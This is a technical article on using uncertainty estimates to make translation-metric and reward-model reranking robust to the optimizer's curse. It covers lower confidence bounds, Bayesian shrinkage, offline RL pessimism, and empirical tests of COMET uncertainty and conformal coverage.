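The worst-case score has no λ, but ensemble size has a similar effect. With normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average 1.16σ below the mean and the lowest of ten is 1.54σ below, so adding members makes the score more pessimistic. The score also depends entirely on the lowest-scoring member, so one badly trained network can decide the ranking.

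The threshold rule is conservative only if the threshold is low. At *t* = 0.85, which is above both means, A almost certainly falls short and B has a 47% chance of reaching it, so the rule prefers B. It prefers A only when *t* is below about 0.80. Ben-Haim uses nearly the same rule without assuming a normal distribution. He selects the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most σ's before the true value falls below the threshold, which is the option with the largest (μ − *t*)/σ.

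### What the penalty guarantees

The LCB comes with a simple guarantee if σ is good enough. Write *q*(*h*) for the true quality of candidate *h*, and suppose that every score is within λσ of it:

$$|q(h)-\mu(h)| \le \lambda\sigma(h)\quad\text{for every candidate } h.$$

Let *b* be the best candidate and *c* the one with the highest LCB. Then

$$q(c)\;\ge\;\mu(c)-\lambda\sigma(c)\;\ge\;\mu(b)-\lambda\sigma(b)\;\ge\;q(b)-2\lambda\sigma(b).$$

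The first inequality holds because *c*'s score is too high by at most λσ(*c*). The second holds because *c* has the highest LCB, and the third because *b*'s score is too low by at most λσ(*b*). Choosing by the LCB therefore loses at most 2λσ(*b*) in quality.

For the candidate *m* with the highest mean score, the same assumption gives

$$q(m)\;\ge\;\mu(m)-\lambda\sigma(m)\;\ge\;\mu(b)-\lambda\sigma(m)\;\ge\;q(b)-\lambda\sigma(b)-\lambda\sigma(m).$$

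The possible loss now includes the uncertainty of the chosen candidate, σ(*m*). A wide search can make this term very large by finding a single candidate whose score is highly uncertain. If λ is 2, the best candidate has a σ of 0.05 and the chosen one has a σ of 0.5, selecting by the mean can lose up to 1.1 in quality, while selecting by the LCB can lose at most 0.2.

The argument also works with any other candidate in place of *b*. If the best translation has a very uncertain score but another is nearly as good and has a reliable score, the translation with the highest LCB will be at most 2λσ worse than that other translation.

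However, the guarantee is weak when all the good candidates are uncertain. With λ = 2, the assumption puts A's quality between 0.77 and 0.83 and B's between 0.54 and 1.14. The LCB selects A, which could be up to 0.37 worse than B, while the mean selects B, which could be up to 0.29 worse than A. With two candidates and symmetric error bounds, choosing the higher mean always gives the smaller worst-case loss. The case for the LCB is therefore strongest with many candidates, since a search is then likely to find one with a very uncertain and badly inflated score. It is also strong when an unexpectedly bad translation does more harm than an equally large surprise in the other direction does good.

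### Why λ has to grow with the number of candidates

The guarantee needs the error bound to hold for all candidates at once. A normally distributed error is within two standard deviations about 95% of the time, but with 100 independent candidates, the probability that all the errors are is only about 1%. To raise that probability to 95%, λ has to be about 2.8 for 10 candidates, 3.5 for 100 and 4.1 for 1,000.

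In the earlier example with one good candidate and many noisy bad ones, the good candidate's LCB is about 1 − 0.1λ. With 9 bad candidates, the highest-scoring bad one scores about 1.5 on average, and λ has to exceed 0.54 to bring that candidate's LCB below the good one's. With 99 bad candidates, λ has to exceed 1.67, and with 999, 2.49. A λ tuned on small candidate lists may therefore be too small for a wider search.

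A larger λ has two drawbacks. It raises the possible loss of 2λσ(*b*) when the best candidate is uncertain, as might happen with an unusual but excellent translation. It also amplifies errors in σ. With five ensemble members, σ is typically off by about a third, so at λ = 3 the penalty is off by about one whole σ. The search then tends to select candidates whose five scores happen to agree, so the optimizer's curse affects the conservative score too. Theory doesn't give a λ that balances these drawbacks for a real metric, so developers have to find one by experiment.

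### Shrinkage toward a prior

Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian correction instead of a fixed penalty. The analyst first states what values are plausible before seeing any estimates, and then combines this prior with the estimates. Noisy estimates move a long way toward the prior, while precise ones hardly move. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, the corrected score is

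$$\hat q = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(\mu-m).$$

With a prior mean of 0.70 and a τ of 0.1, translation A's score drops from 0.80 to 0.798 and translation B's drops from 0.84 to 0.743, so A ranks higher. If τ is 0.3, B's score drops only to 0.812 and B ranks higher. A wider prior makes very good translations more plausible, so B's high mean needs less correction.

When σ is small compared with τ, the correction is close to a variance penalty with λ = (μ − *m*)/τ². This partly justifies the variance-penalized score and explains why its λ depends on the units. But shrinkage raises scores below the prior mean, whereas the LCB lowers every uncertain score. If all the candidates are bad, shrinkage favours the most uncertain one because it has the best chance of being better than its score indicates.

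*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that shrinkage improves the choice as well as the estimate. If the prior and the noise model are right, the corrected score is the average true quality given everything the analyst knows. The candidate with the highest corrected score is therefore the best choice on average, and its score isn't too high on average. Any further penalty can lower the average quality but not raise it. A system that aims for the highest average quality therefore needs an LCB only to the extent that its probabilities are wrong.

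They are often wrong. The same post notes that people's priors tend to be wider than the true spread of values, which leaves part of the bias in place. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical version shrinks the scores toward a mix of the prior mean and the average of the estimates themselves, so it depends less on the analyst's guess. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), a study of selection in experiments, warns that Bayesian results are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. It adds a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity.

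Training already shrinks the scores of learned metrics. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average human rating of all the inputs that the network cannot tell apart. A metric that always made this prediction would have no optimizer's curse on candidates similar to its training data, because the translations it scored 0.8 would have an average rating of 0.8. The figure of 2.51*s* for 100 candidates therefore probably overstates the problem on ordinary machine translations. It may understate the problem on the strange outputs that a search can reach, where no ratings support either the score or its shrinkage.

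### Pessimism in offline learning

A metric trained on a fixed set of human ratings is in much the same position as a system in offline reinforcement learning, which has to learn from a fixed set of past decisions and cannot try anything new. The LCB's guarantee is a simple case of what reinforcement learning researchers have proved about that problem.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use a multi-armed bandit, a set of actions with unknown average rewards, to explain the problem. If the data contains *N* trials of an action and each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the average of those trials has a standard deviation of 1/√*N*. This uncertainty is 0.1 for an action with 100 trials and 1 for an action with one trial. A system that picks the highest average will often choose an action because it has few trials and one of them went well.

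They split the resulting loss into three parts. The first comes from imperfect optimization and disappears if the system takes the action with the highest estimate. The second, which they call intrinsic uncertainty, comes from errors in the estimates for the optimal actions. Pessimism can remove the third, "spurious correlation", which arises because the same data determines both the choice and the errors in the estimates, so the system favours actions whose values it happens to overestimate.

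If the penalty is at least as large as every error, spurious correlation can no longer add to the loss. The remaining loss is at most twice the penalty on the optimal choices, summed over the steps of the task. With a single step, this bound is the 2λσ(*b*) from above. The bound depends on how well the data covers the best choices, not the others.

For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, Jin and colleagues also construct a penalty that provably bounds the errors with high probability. The penalty is large for actions whose features are rare in the data. They show that no method can do much better in the worst case, so no choice of penalty can remove the limit set by intrinsic uncertainty. There is no comparable proof for the σ of a neural translation metric. The spread of an ensemble or of dropout passes may be a useful signal, but λσ is not guaranteed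 to exceed the error on an unfamiliar translation.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows how the loss depends on the data's coverage of the best action. In a bandit, a coverage number of *C* means that the best action gets at least 1/*C* of the trials, so at least a tenth when *C* = 10. With *N* trials, the LCB's average loss is at most about √(*C*/*N*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is 0.1 for *C* = 10 and *N* = 1,000. Using the LCB doesn't require knowing *C*, and no method does better in general when *C* is at least 2.

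However, when the best action makes up more than half the trials, simply choosing the most frequent action, whatever its rewards, can do better, with a loss that shrinks exponentially with *N*. Such data might come from an expert who usually acts well, and the frequency of an action then contains information that its estimated reward doesn't. The rough equivalent in translation would be to stay close to what a good translation model usually produces, which requires no uncertainty estimate from the metric. But when the right action depends on the situation, Rashidinejad and colleagues found that the LCB was optimal over the whole range of data, from expert to unsystematic.

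### Pessimism without a σ for each candidate

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for reranking, where a language model generates *n* responses to a prompt and a reward model selects one. In the paper, ε² is the reward model's mean squared error over the responses that the language model normally generates.

Reranking *n* responses makes any response at most *n* times as likely as before. If the metric's root-mean-square error before reranking is ε, the mean squared error on the selected responses is therefore at most *n*ε², and the average error is at most ε√*n*. This worst case grows much faster than the √(2 ln *n*) for normal errors, because real errors can be concentrated in a few outputs. Suppose a metric scores 99% of translations perfectly and overrates the rest by 1, enough for any of them to win. Then ε is only 0.1, but an overrated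 translation wins about 10% of the time with 10 candidates, 63% with 100, and practically always with 1,000.

Their bound on the total loss from reranking has two terms. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

where *R* is the highest possible reward. *C* again measures coverage: it is the average number of times by which an ideal system is more likely than the language model to give each of the ideal system's responses. The first term falls with *n*, since a longer list is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because a longer list also contains more errors to exploit. Even with the best choice of *n*, the loss can be proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that any method can lose at least √*C* · ε/4 on some problems, which is much less when ε is small. At ε = 0.001, for example, ε^(2/3) is 0.01.

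Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves a loss proportional to √*C* · ε. It discards responses with rewards below a cutoff and samples from the rest with weights proportional to how far their rewards exceed it. A parameter β limits the weights, so no response can become more than about *R*/β times as likely as it was before. Generating more responses therefore doesn't concentrate sampling further on rare outputs, and the loss stays below a fixed bound however large *n* becomes.

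This method penalizes distance from the language model's usual output instead of the reward model's uncertainty about each response. It needs no ensemble or trained error predictor, but it cannot distinguish a rare response that the reward model scores accurately from one that the reward model badly overrates.

Huang and colleagues used the weakest of their four reward models to rerank 8,192 responses to school mathematics problems from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. Ordinary reranking lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the language model's usual accuracy, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, ordinary reranking raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even with the best β for each. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary reranking is already near-optimal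 when an answer is simply right or wrong. Translation quality is more graded, so the pessimistic method's advantage could be larger there, but they didn't test translation.

### When optimism is the better rule

Online learning systems often add the uncertainty instead of subtracting it, choosing the option with the highest μ + λσ. Jin and colleagues describe their penalty as this bonus with its sign flipped. The right sign depends on whether the system learns the true quality of its choices and can use that knowledge in later ones.

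Suppose a developer can pay for one accurate human rating before choosing between A and B, and treats μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Rating A would add almost no information because its quality is already clear. B's rating could be 0.95 or 0.65. The developer chooses B if its rating is above 0.80, and A otherwise. The expected quality of the final choice is then about 0.88, compared with 0.84 for choosing B without a rating. An optimistic rule correctly favours rating B. A pessimistic rule would favour rating A, so the developer would never find out whether B was excellent.

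An optimistic mistake does little harm here because the rating corrects it. Without a rating, the system returns the overrated translation to the user and the mistake goes uncorrected. The same system can therefore use both rules. For example, it can use μ + λσ to decide which candidates deserve a more resource-intensive evaluation, as one bandit method for reranking does, and then return the candidate with the best mean or LCB. Training against a fixed metric calls for pessimism because thousands of steps can pass without a human rating. If people regularly rate new outputs and developers retrain the metric on those ratings, some optimism helps decide which outputs to collect for rating.

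### Where the penalty fails

In reranking, the candidates are translations of the same sentence by the same model, so they may all have nearly the same σ, and the penalty would have little effect on the ranking. Suppose σ is about 0.1 for every translation of a simple sentence and 0.4 for every translation of a legal clause. If the metric's errors are larger on the legal clause, σ predicts them well across the dataset, but subtracting it doesn't change which translation ranks first for either sentence. The penalty can improve reranking only if σ differs between good and overrated translations of the same source.

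Errors that all members of an ensemble share are a more serious problem. Suppose a translation contains a wrong year, people would rate it 0.4, and five metrics all score it close to 0.9 with a σ of 0.01. Offsetting that error would take a λ of 50, which would also reject nearly every translation on which the metrics disagree slightly. Averaging makes this worse in one respect, because it cancels much of the random variation between the members and leaves an error that is largely shared, which their spread doesn't measure. Shared errors affect the ranking only if they differ between candidates, for example when all the metrics overrate one translation, which can then win.

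Aleatoric uncertainty can make the penalty reject good translations. Suppose people rate a free, idiomatic translation 0.85 on average but disagree about it (σ = 0.25), and rate a literal translation 0.75 with little disagreement (σ = 0.05). At λ = 1 the LCBs are 0.60 and 0.70, so the literal translation wins even though readers on average prefer the idiomatic one. The metric's mean scores were correct, and the penalty introduced the mistake. A publisher who wants to avoid translations that some readers would strongly dislike might still accept this result, but the penalty would then be serving the publisher's preference, not preventing exploitation of the metric.

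## Tests on human-rated translations: does the uncertainty track the metric's errors?

A penalty can help only if σ is larger where the metric's errors are larger. To check this, researchers can take translations that people have already rated and compare σ for each one with the distance between the metric's score and the human rating. WMT collects such ratings every year, so the test needs no new annotation.

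### How to grade an uncertainty estimate

The uncertainty–error correlation is the Pearson correlation between σ and the absolute error |q* − μ| over the test translations. It is 0 if σ and the absolute error have no linear relation and 1 if the error rises exactly linearly with σ. Glushkova and colleagues call it the uncertainty Pearson score (UPS). They expect high values to be hard to reach, because the metric could then use σ to correct its own scores.

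Even a perfect σ falls well short of 1, because it gives the typical size of an error and individual errors vary around that by chance. Suppose every σ is exactly right, the errors are normally distributed, and the standard deviation of the σ values is *c* times their mean. The correlation is then about

$$r = \frac{0.80\,c}{\sqrt{c^2+0.36}}.$$

This gives 0.31 for *c* = 0.25 and 0.51 for *c* = 0.5, and it never exceeds 0.80. A correlation of 0.3 can therefore come from a poor σ that varies a lot or from a perfect σ that varies little. In the second case, the penalty differs little between translations. For example, if σ averages 0.4 and *c* is 0.25, most translations have a σ between 0.3 and 0.5, so at λ = 1 their penalties differ by at most 0.2.

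Calibration error measures whether the intervals have the right width. For each of *M* confidence levels γ, the researchers count the share of human ratings that fall inside the interval, acc(γ), and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{b=1}^{M}\bigl|\text{acc}(\gamma_b)-\gamma_b\bigr|.$$

If the 80% intervals contain only 70% of the ratings, that level contributes 0.10. Sharpness is the average predicted variance, so a lower number means narrower intervals. The negative log-likelihood is the loss that heteroscedastic regression minimizes in training, plus a constant, computed on new ratings. It depends on both the accuracy of the score and σ, and it is highest when a large error comes with a small σ.

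The baseline that gives every translation the same variance has no correlation with the errors, yet it does well on some of the other measures. For English–German, Glushkova and colleagues found that dropout cut the calibration error from the baseline's 0.079 to 0.014 but lowered the negative log-likelihood only from 1.337 to 1.330. Each method did well on the measure used to set its variance, since they had calibrated dropout to minimize calibration error and set the baseline's variance to minimize negative log-likelihood. Correlation is the most informative of these measures for reranking, because changing λ can compensate for a σ that is uniformly too large or too small.

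### Early results with dropout and ensembles

Glushkova and colleagues tested COMET on nine language pairs from WMT 2020. With errors measured against direct assessments (DA), the correlation between dropout uncertainty and the metric's errors was 0.284 for English–German and 0.207 for English–Czech, but only 0.064 for English–Chinese and 0.015 for English–Tamil. The average over the nine pairs was 0.16 for dropout and 0.21 for a five-member ensemble. Nearly all of the ensemble's lead comes from English–Chinese, where its correlation was 0.477. Without that pair, both methods average 0.17.

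Better ratings raised these numbers considerably. When Glushkova and colleagues compared the same metric with MQM ratings from the same corpus, dropout's correlation rose from 0.284 to 0.409 for English–German and from 0.109 to 0.309 for Chinese–English. COMET was still trained only on direct assessments, so the ratings explain the improvement. The test counts any difference between score and rating as the metric's error, including any part due to the rater. If a careless rater gives a good translation a low rating, an accurate score with a small σ looks like an overconfident mistake.

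*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) provides similar evidence from a related task, marking which words in a translation are wrong. The correlations of all the reported methods rose as more annotators contributed labels, so correlations measured against a single rater probably understate how well σ tracks the metric's own errors.

Glushkova and colleagues also ran the test with a version of COMET that predicts how much editing a translation needs, which is less subjective than a quality rating. The uncertainty estimates from dropout and ensembles correlated with the metric's errors at 0.376 to 0.498 for three of the four language pairs, but at only 0.173 and 0.216 for English–Czech.

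The correlation also depends on the reference. The English–German data has two independently written references and a third that paraphrases the first as freely as possible. Dropout's correlation was 0.409 and 0.400 with the independent references and 0.275 with the paraphrase. Averaging the scores over both independent references made the intervals narrower and the scores more accurate, but lowered the correlation to 0.389, from 0.407 with one of the two picked at random. So narrower intervals don't necessarily come with a better σ. The drop with the paraphrase could matter for MBR decoding, where the references are other machine translations of unknown quality.

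### Estimators trained on ratings or errors

Zerva and colleagues compared dropout and ensembles with methods that learn σ from human ratings. The DA test covered 16 language pairs from WMT 2020, and the MQM test covered three from WMT 2021. Before the MQM test, they fine-tuned the models on MQM ratings from 2020, except the KL model, which they trained on those ratings alone.

| Estimator | Correlation, 2020 DA | Correlation, 2021 MQM | Calibration error, 2021 | Average variance, 2021 | Negative log-likelihood, 2021 |
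|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same variance for every translation | – | – | 0.055 | 0.371 | 2.090 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.106 | 0.179 | 0.024 | 0.334 | 1.686 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.134 | 0.128 | 0.051 | 0.236 | 2.631 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 0.177 | 0.307 | 0.041 | 0.284 | 2.264 |
| Heteroscedastic regression with dropout | 0.254 | 0.311 | 0.037 | 0.388 | 1.614 |
| KL fit to several raters | – | 0.296 | 0.046 | 0.273 | 2.595 |
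| Direct uncertainty prediction | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.039 | 0.634 | 1.778 |

The trained estimators have the higher correlations on both sets of ratings. The ensemble is overconfident on the MQM data, where it has the narrowest intervals and the worst negative log-likelihood. Heteroscedastic regression ranks the errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.307, but its negative log-likelihood is also worse than the constant variance's because it underestimates some large errors. Adding dropout corrects much of this, but it takes 100 times the computation and lowers the score's correlation with human ratings on the DA data from 0.444 to 0.429.

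The correlations behind these averages differ widely between languages. For translation into English on the DA data, they were only 0.055 for dropout, 0.053 for ensembles and 0.089 for direct uncertainty prediction (DUP). English–Chinese is again a high outlier, with 0.560 for ensembles, 0.722 for DUP and 0.728 for heteroscedastic regression, although dropout got only 0.083. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.72 requires the standard deviation of σ to exceed its mean. Probably a minority of those translations had very large errors of a kind that most of the estimators could detect.

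DUP also had an advantage in the DA test. Its error predictor was trained on other documents in the 2020 data, so its training examples included the metric's errors on output from the same translation systems used in the test. The other methods used that data only for calibration.

The trained estimators' lead over dropout depended on training with the same kind of ratings used in the test. Zerva and colleagues repeated the MQM test without fine-tuning, so the models had been trained only on direct assessments. For English–German, heteroscedastic regression fell from 0.236 to 0.094 and DUP from 0.186 to 0.038, while dropout stayed at 0.13. For Chinese–English, heteroscedastic regression with dropout fell from 0.380 to −0.006. The fine-tuned estimators kept their lead on English–Russian, even though the fine-tuning data had no translations for that pair. Heteroscedastic regression reached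 0.308 and DUP 0.260, compared with 0.136 for dropout.

This is a reason for caution about using a trained σ against exploitation. Changing the rating scheme alone removed most of the advantage, even though two rating schemes for the same kind of text differ far less than a WMT submission differs from the hotel sentence that BLEURT overrated.

### Unfamiliar text and bad references

Zerva and colleagues also tested whether each estimator responds to the kind of uncertainty it is meant to capture. For epistemic uncertainty, they used models fine-tuned on news and compared their average predicted variance on news and on TED talks, which are transcribed speech. They expected higher variance on the talks because the models had been trained on less text like them.

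Dropout gave the opposite result, a lower variance on the talks for all three language pairs. The ensemble's variance was also lower on the English–Russian talks. Heteroscedastic regression gave about the same variance for both domains. Only DUP gave a higher variance on the talks, and only for English–German and English–Russian. Zerva and colleagues suggest that noisier data may have hidden the effect for Chinese–English, because DUP learns the total error, not just its epistemic part.

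They conclude that the spread between versions of a metric measures epistemic uncertainty poorly. However, their results leave it unclear whether the talks were harder for COMET at all. The constant-variance baseline, which equals the metric's mean squared error on held-out ratings, was lower on the talks than in the other domain for every language pair: 0.146 compared with 0.228 for English–German, 0.229 compared with 0.338 for English–Russian, and 0.397 compared with 0.516 for Chinese–English. If the ratings of both domains are on the same scale, COMET made smaller errors on the talks, so a lower σ was correct.

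Within the talks, the ensemble's σ was also more informative than the averages suggest. After recalibration on rated talks, its correlation with the errors was 0.371 for English–German, 0.271 for English–Russian and 0.230 for Chinese–English, compared with 0.075, 0.144 and 0.157 on news. An estimator can misjudge a whole domain and still rank the errors within it. Ranking them matters more for reranking, since all the candidates for a sentence come from the same domain. But detecting an exploited metric requires a σ that rises on unusual output, and neither news nor TED talks are unusual enough to test that.

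The test for aleatoric uncertainty used bad references. The 2021 English–German data includes four human references per sentence, each with its own MQM rating. Zerva and colleagues kept the sentences where the best and worst references differed by at least 10 points, which corresponds to two or more major errors. They scored each translation once with the good reference and once with the bad one, and counted how often σ was lower with the good one. This happened much more often with heteroscedastic regression and the KL model than with dropout, ensembles or DUP. In one example, the translation was identical to a perfect reference, but dropout gave a lower σ with a faulty one.

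The result shows that a σ trained on ratings can detect a problem in the metric's input that the spread between passes misses. This could help with MBR decoding, where some of the stand-in references will be bad, but not with quality estimation, which has no reference.

### A newer test without references

Zouhar and colleagues ran a larger comparison with a newer version of COMET that scores translations against the source alone, as a reranker would. They trained on ratings from 2019 to 2022 and tested on about 116,000 rated translations from WMT 2023 in eight language pairs. They left out WMT 2024 because its new annotation protocol lowered the correlations of all metrics.

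Dropout did best here, unlike in the earlier results. The correlation between its σ and the errors was 0.201 with two passes, 0.301 with ten and 0.333 with a hundred, so the last 90 passes added little. But this σ is for the averaged dropout score, which is less accurate than an ordinary one. When Zouhar and colleagues paired the dropout σ with the ordinary score, the correlation with the errors fell to 0.134.

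They attribute the drop to the mismatch between the score and the σ. The drop also suggests that much of the 0.333 comes from errors that dropout itself introduces. Switching off units disturbs some scores more than others, and the most disturbed scores would have both a large spread and a large error. The σ would then predict errors that don't occur without dropout, which doesn't help a system that uses scores computed without it.

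Instant Confidence COMET's uncertainty reached a correlation of 0.228 with the metric's errors in a single pass at its best setting, and its scores were about as accurate as ordinary COMET's. Other values of the training weight β gave correlations as low as 0.200. DUP reached 0.216 with two networks, and the heteroscedastic model that Zouhar and colleagues had failed to reproduce properly reached 0.206. The best one-pass method is therefore about as good as those that need more computation, except for dropout, whose scores are less accurate.

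With a correlation of 0.228, σ is a poor predictor of the metric's error on any single translation, but it can still identify groups of translations with larger errors. Zouhar and colleagues sorted the translations into 100 bins by predicted error and found that the average actual error rose with the prediction, exceeding 20 points in the least confident bin. Each bin averages over more than a thousand translations, which cancels most of the chance variation. A developer could more safely use such a σ to reject the least reliable scores than to choose between two candidates with similar scores.

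The same researchers got a correlation of 0.44 from layer 9 of their early-exit model. But that model predicts the distance from COMET's own final score, which contains no rater noise, not from the human rating.

### Why the results differ

Published correlations between dropout's uncertainty and the metric's errors range from −0.11 to 0.506, and dropout ranks last in some comparisons and first in another. Part of this variation is explained by how dropout affects the scores themselves. In the tests by Zerva and colleagues, averaged dropout scores were about as accurate as ordinary ones on the DA data (0.443 and 0.444), so dropout added few errors that the spread of its scores could then predict. In the newer version of COMET, dropout apparently did add such errors.

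The correlation also depends on how it is averaged. Glushkova and colleagues and Zerva and colleagues computed it separately for each language pair and averaged the results, while Zerva and Martins computed a single correlation over all of the WMT 2020 translations. For COMET, the single correlation was lower than the average for dropout (0.04 versus 0.106) and ensembles (0.07 versus 0.134), but higher for heteroscedastic regression (0.24 versus 0.177) and DUP (0.27 versus 0.182). Quantile regression, which Zerva and Martins added, had the highest correlation, at 0.34.

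When language pairs are pooled, an estimator can raise its correlation just by predicting larger errors for some pairs than for others. Suppose the metric's errors average 0.2 in one pair and 0.6 in another, and an estimator always gives 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Its estimates have no correlation with the errors within either pair, but a clearly positive correlation over both together. Some of the trained estimators' gain may come from this, since they could learn from the ratings which pairs tend to have large errors. A reranker cannot use such information because all its candidates are in the same language.

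The results also depend on the metric. In the pooled test, the correlation between dropout uncertainty and error was 0.29 for BLEURT, 0.02 for UniTE, and −0.11 for COMET-QE, the version of COMET that needs no reference. The negative correlation means that the passes tended to agree more where the error was larger, so subtracting σ would tend to favour unreliable scores. For COMET-QE, quantile regression dropped to 0.20 and DUP did best with 0.29. The change in score when source and translation are swapped, which needs no training, reached 0.13. Reranking relies on reference-free metrics, so the COMET-QE results are more relevant to it than the better results for reference-based COMET.

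A high correlation between uncertainty and error can also be a sign of a weak metric. Zouhar and colleagues raise the possibility that a worse model's errors are easier to predict. For example, a metric that gives every translation the same average score has large errors on very good and very bad translations and small errors on the rest. A second network that could judge quality would predict these errors well, even though the metric's scores are worthless.

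In the tests by Zerva and colleagues on translation into English, BLEURT's scores had a correlation of only 0.080 with the human ratings, but DUP predicted BLEURT's errors with a correlation of 0.320, compared with 0.089 for COMET's errors. A developer comparing two metrics should therefore check the accuracy of the scores before the quality of σ. If a second network can predict the direction of the errors as well as their size, correcting the score would be better than penalizing it.

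Some of the variation is noise. Glushkova and colleagues and Zerva and colleagues both ran 100 dropout passes of COMET on the 2020 direct assessments. Both got 0.284 for English–German, but their results differ for English–Tamil (0.015 and 0.077) and English–Czech (0.207 and 0.149). Their COMET models and data splits were not identical, and a difference of 0.05 between two estimators on one language pair is probably too small to mean much.

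### From rated sentences to competing candidates

Reranking depends on how σ differs between translations of the same sentence, but all of these correlations mix translations of different sentences. The WMT data would allow a more direct test because several systems translate each source, nine of them in the English–German MQM data that Glushkova and colleagues used. Subtracting each source's average σ and average error before computing the correlation would remove the effect of sentence difficulty and leave only the differences between translations. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) makes this distinction for the scores themselves, reporting how well each metric orders the translations of a sentence and, separately, how well it orders all the translations together. Reporting both results for σ would be much more informative about reranking than the pooled correlation alone.

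σ may also carry little information beyond the score itself. DUP's correlation in the WMT 2023 test was 0.216 when the error predictor received COMET's score as an input and 0.135 when it did not, so errors evidently tend to be larger at some score levels than at others. But a σ that depends only on the score usually cannot change the ranking. Suppose σ = 0.3μ, so that higher scores are less certain. Candidates with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 have σ values of 0.27 and 0.24, and at λ = 1 their penalized scores are 0.63 and 0.56. The order stays the same for any λ below 3.3, and above that the candidate with the lowest score ranks first. σ can help to choose between candidates only to the extent that it varies among those with the same score.

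The correlation also uses the absolute error, which treats overrating and underrating alike. A metric might score free translations too low, with a large σ, and fluent mistranslations too high, with a small σ. If the free translations are more common, the correlation is positive, but the penalty would lower the scores of good translations further and leave the mistranslations ranked above them. To rule this out, a test would have to check that σ is high where the signed error, μ − q*, is large and positive.

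Finally, the rated translations came from systems that entered WMT and were not chosen for scoring high on the metric under test. A correlation over them mostly reflects ordinary errors and is barely affected by rare ones. For example, if the correlation over 1,000 translations is 0.3, it falls by less than 0.01 when we add one that the metric badly overrates, with an error three standard deviations above average and a σ one standard deviation below average. But if a similar translation were among 1,000 candidates for one sentence, its inflated score could easily make it the top candidate, and its small σ would keep its penalty small.

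## Coverage guarantees and what selection does to them

The lower confidence bound (LCB), μ − λσ, is only a bound if human ratings rarely fall below it. With normally distributed errors and a correct σ, the interval μ ± 1.64σ contains 90% of the ratings, and 95% of ratings lie above its lower end. Researchers can check this by measuring coverage, the share of ratings that the intervals contain. Most estimators' intervals contain fewer ratings than intended, even on ordinary translations. A statistical correction restores the intended coverage on average, but not for a translation selected for its high score.

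### How often the interval contains the human rating

Zerva and Martins measured the coverage of COMET intervals meant to contain 90% of the ratings in the WMT 2020 direct assessments. They then tried two corrections: the affine calibration that replaces σ² with *a*σ² + *b*, and conformal prediction.

| Estimator | Raw coverage | After affine calibration | After conformal prediction | Conformal multiplier |
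|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 23.8% | 66.6% | 90.0% | 8.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 29.1% | 66.2% | 91.3% | 6.99 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 82.0% | 68.3% | 89.9% | 1.28 |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | 86.0% | 66.1% | 89.9% | 1.11 |
| Quantile regression | 77.8% | – | 90.2% | 1.29 |

The raw dropout intervals miss the human rating about three times in four. Dropout and ensembles have such low coverage because scores from different versions of the metric differ much less from each other than from human ratings. The other three estimators learn from human ratings, so their intervals start out much closer to the right width.

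Affine calibration left the coverage of the first four estimators between 66% and 69%, which made two of them worse. It also lowered the coverage of a version of quantile regression with symmetric intervals from 78.7% to 49.0%. The calibration minimizes the average calibration error over all confidence levels, and this average can be low even when the error at one level is large. For example, intervals with nominal levels of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% might contain 15, 25, 34, 42, 49, 55, 60, 64 and 67% of the ratings. The average gap is then about 8 points, although the 90% interval falls 23 points short. This happens when most errors are small compared with σ but a minority are very large. Widening all the intervals until the 90% interval contained 90% of the ratings would make the others contain far too many, and the average gap would grow.

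A small average gap between confidence level and coverage limits how far coverage can fall short at the 90% level. The intervals for lower confidence levels lie inside the 90% interval, so if the 90% interval contains only 66% of the ratings, none of them can contain more. The average gap over evenly spaced levels must then be at least 3 points. Glushkova and colleagues reported 1.4 points for dropout on English–German, so their 90% intervals must have contained more than 66%. Zerva and Martins drew their calibration data from 16 language pairs, and a single correction for all of them may fit worse.

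### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of the intervals from the metric's errors on held-out translations, without assuming that the errors are normally distributed. Zerva and Martins used the split version, which has four steps:

1. Set aside *n* translations with human ratings that the metric has not trained on.
2. For each one, divide the metric's absolute error by half the width of its raw interval: $s_i = |q^*_i-\mu_i|/(1.64\,\sigma_i)$. A value of 2 means that the interval would have to be twice as wide to reach the human rating.
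3. Sort these values and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. This value is the multiplier *k*. For 90% intervals and *n* = 1,000, it is the 901st smallest.
4. Give each new translation the interval μ ± *k* · 1.64σ.

If no two of the values are equal, the probability that the new interval contains the human rating satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{rating in interval}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

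With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is therefore between 90% and 90.1%. The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. The new translation's value of *s* is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values, so the chance that it ranks 901st or lower is 901/1,001.

This guarantee doesn't require σ to be informative. If σ were a random number, the method would still reach 90% coverage by making the intervals wide enough.

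### What the multiplier does to a ranking

The multiplier applies to an interval that already extends 1.64σ on each side of the mean, so for dropout the lower end of the corrected interval is 8.08 × 1.64, or about 13.3, standard deviations below the mean. The distance is about 11.5σ for ensembles, 2.1σ for heteroscedastic regression, and 1.8σ for direct uncertainty prediction.

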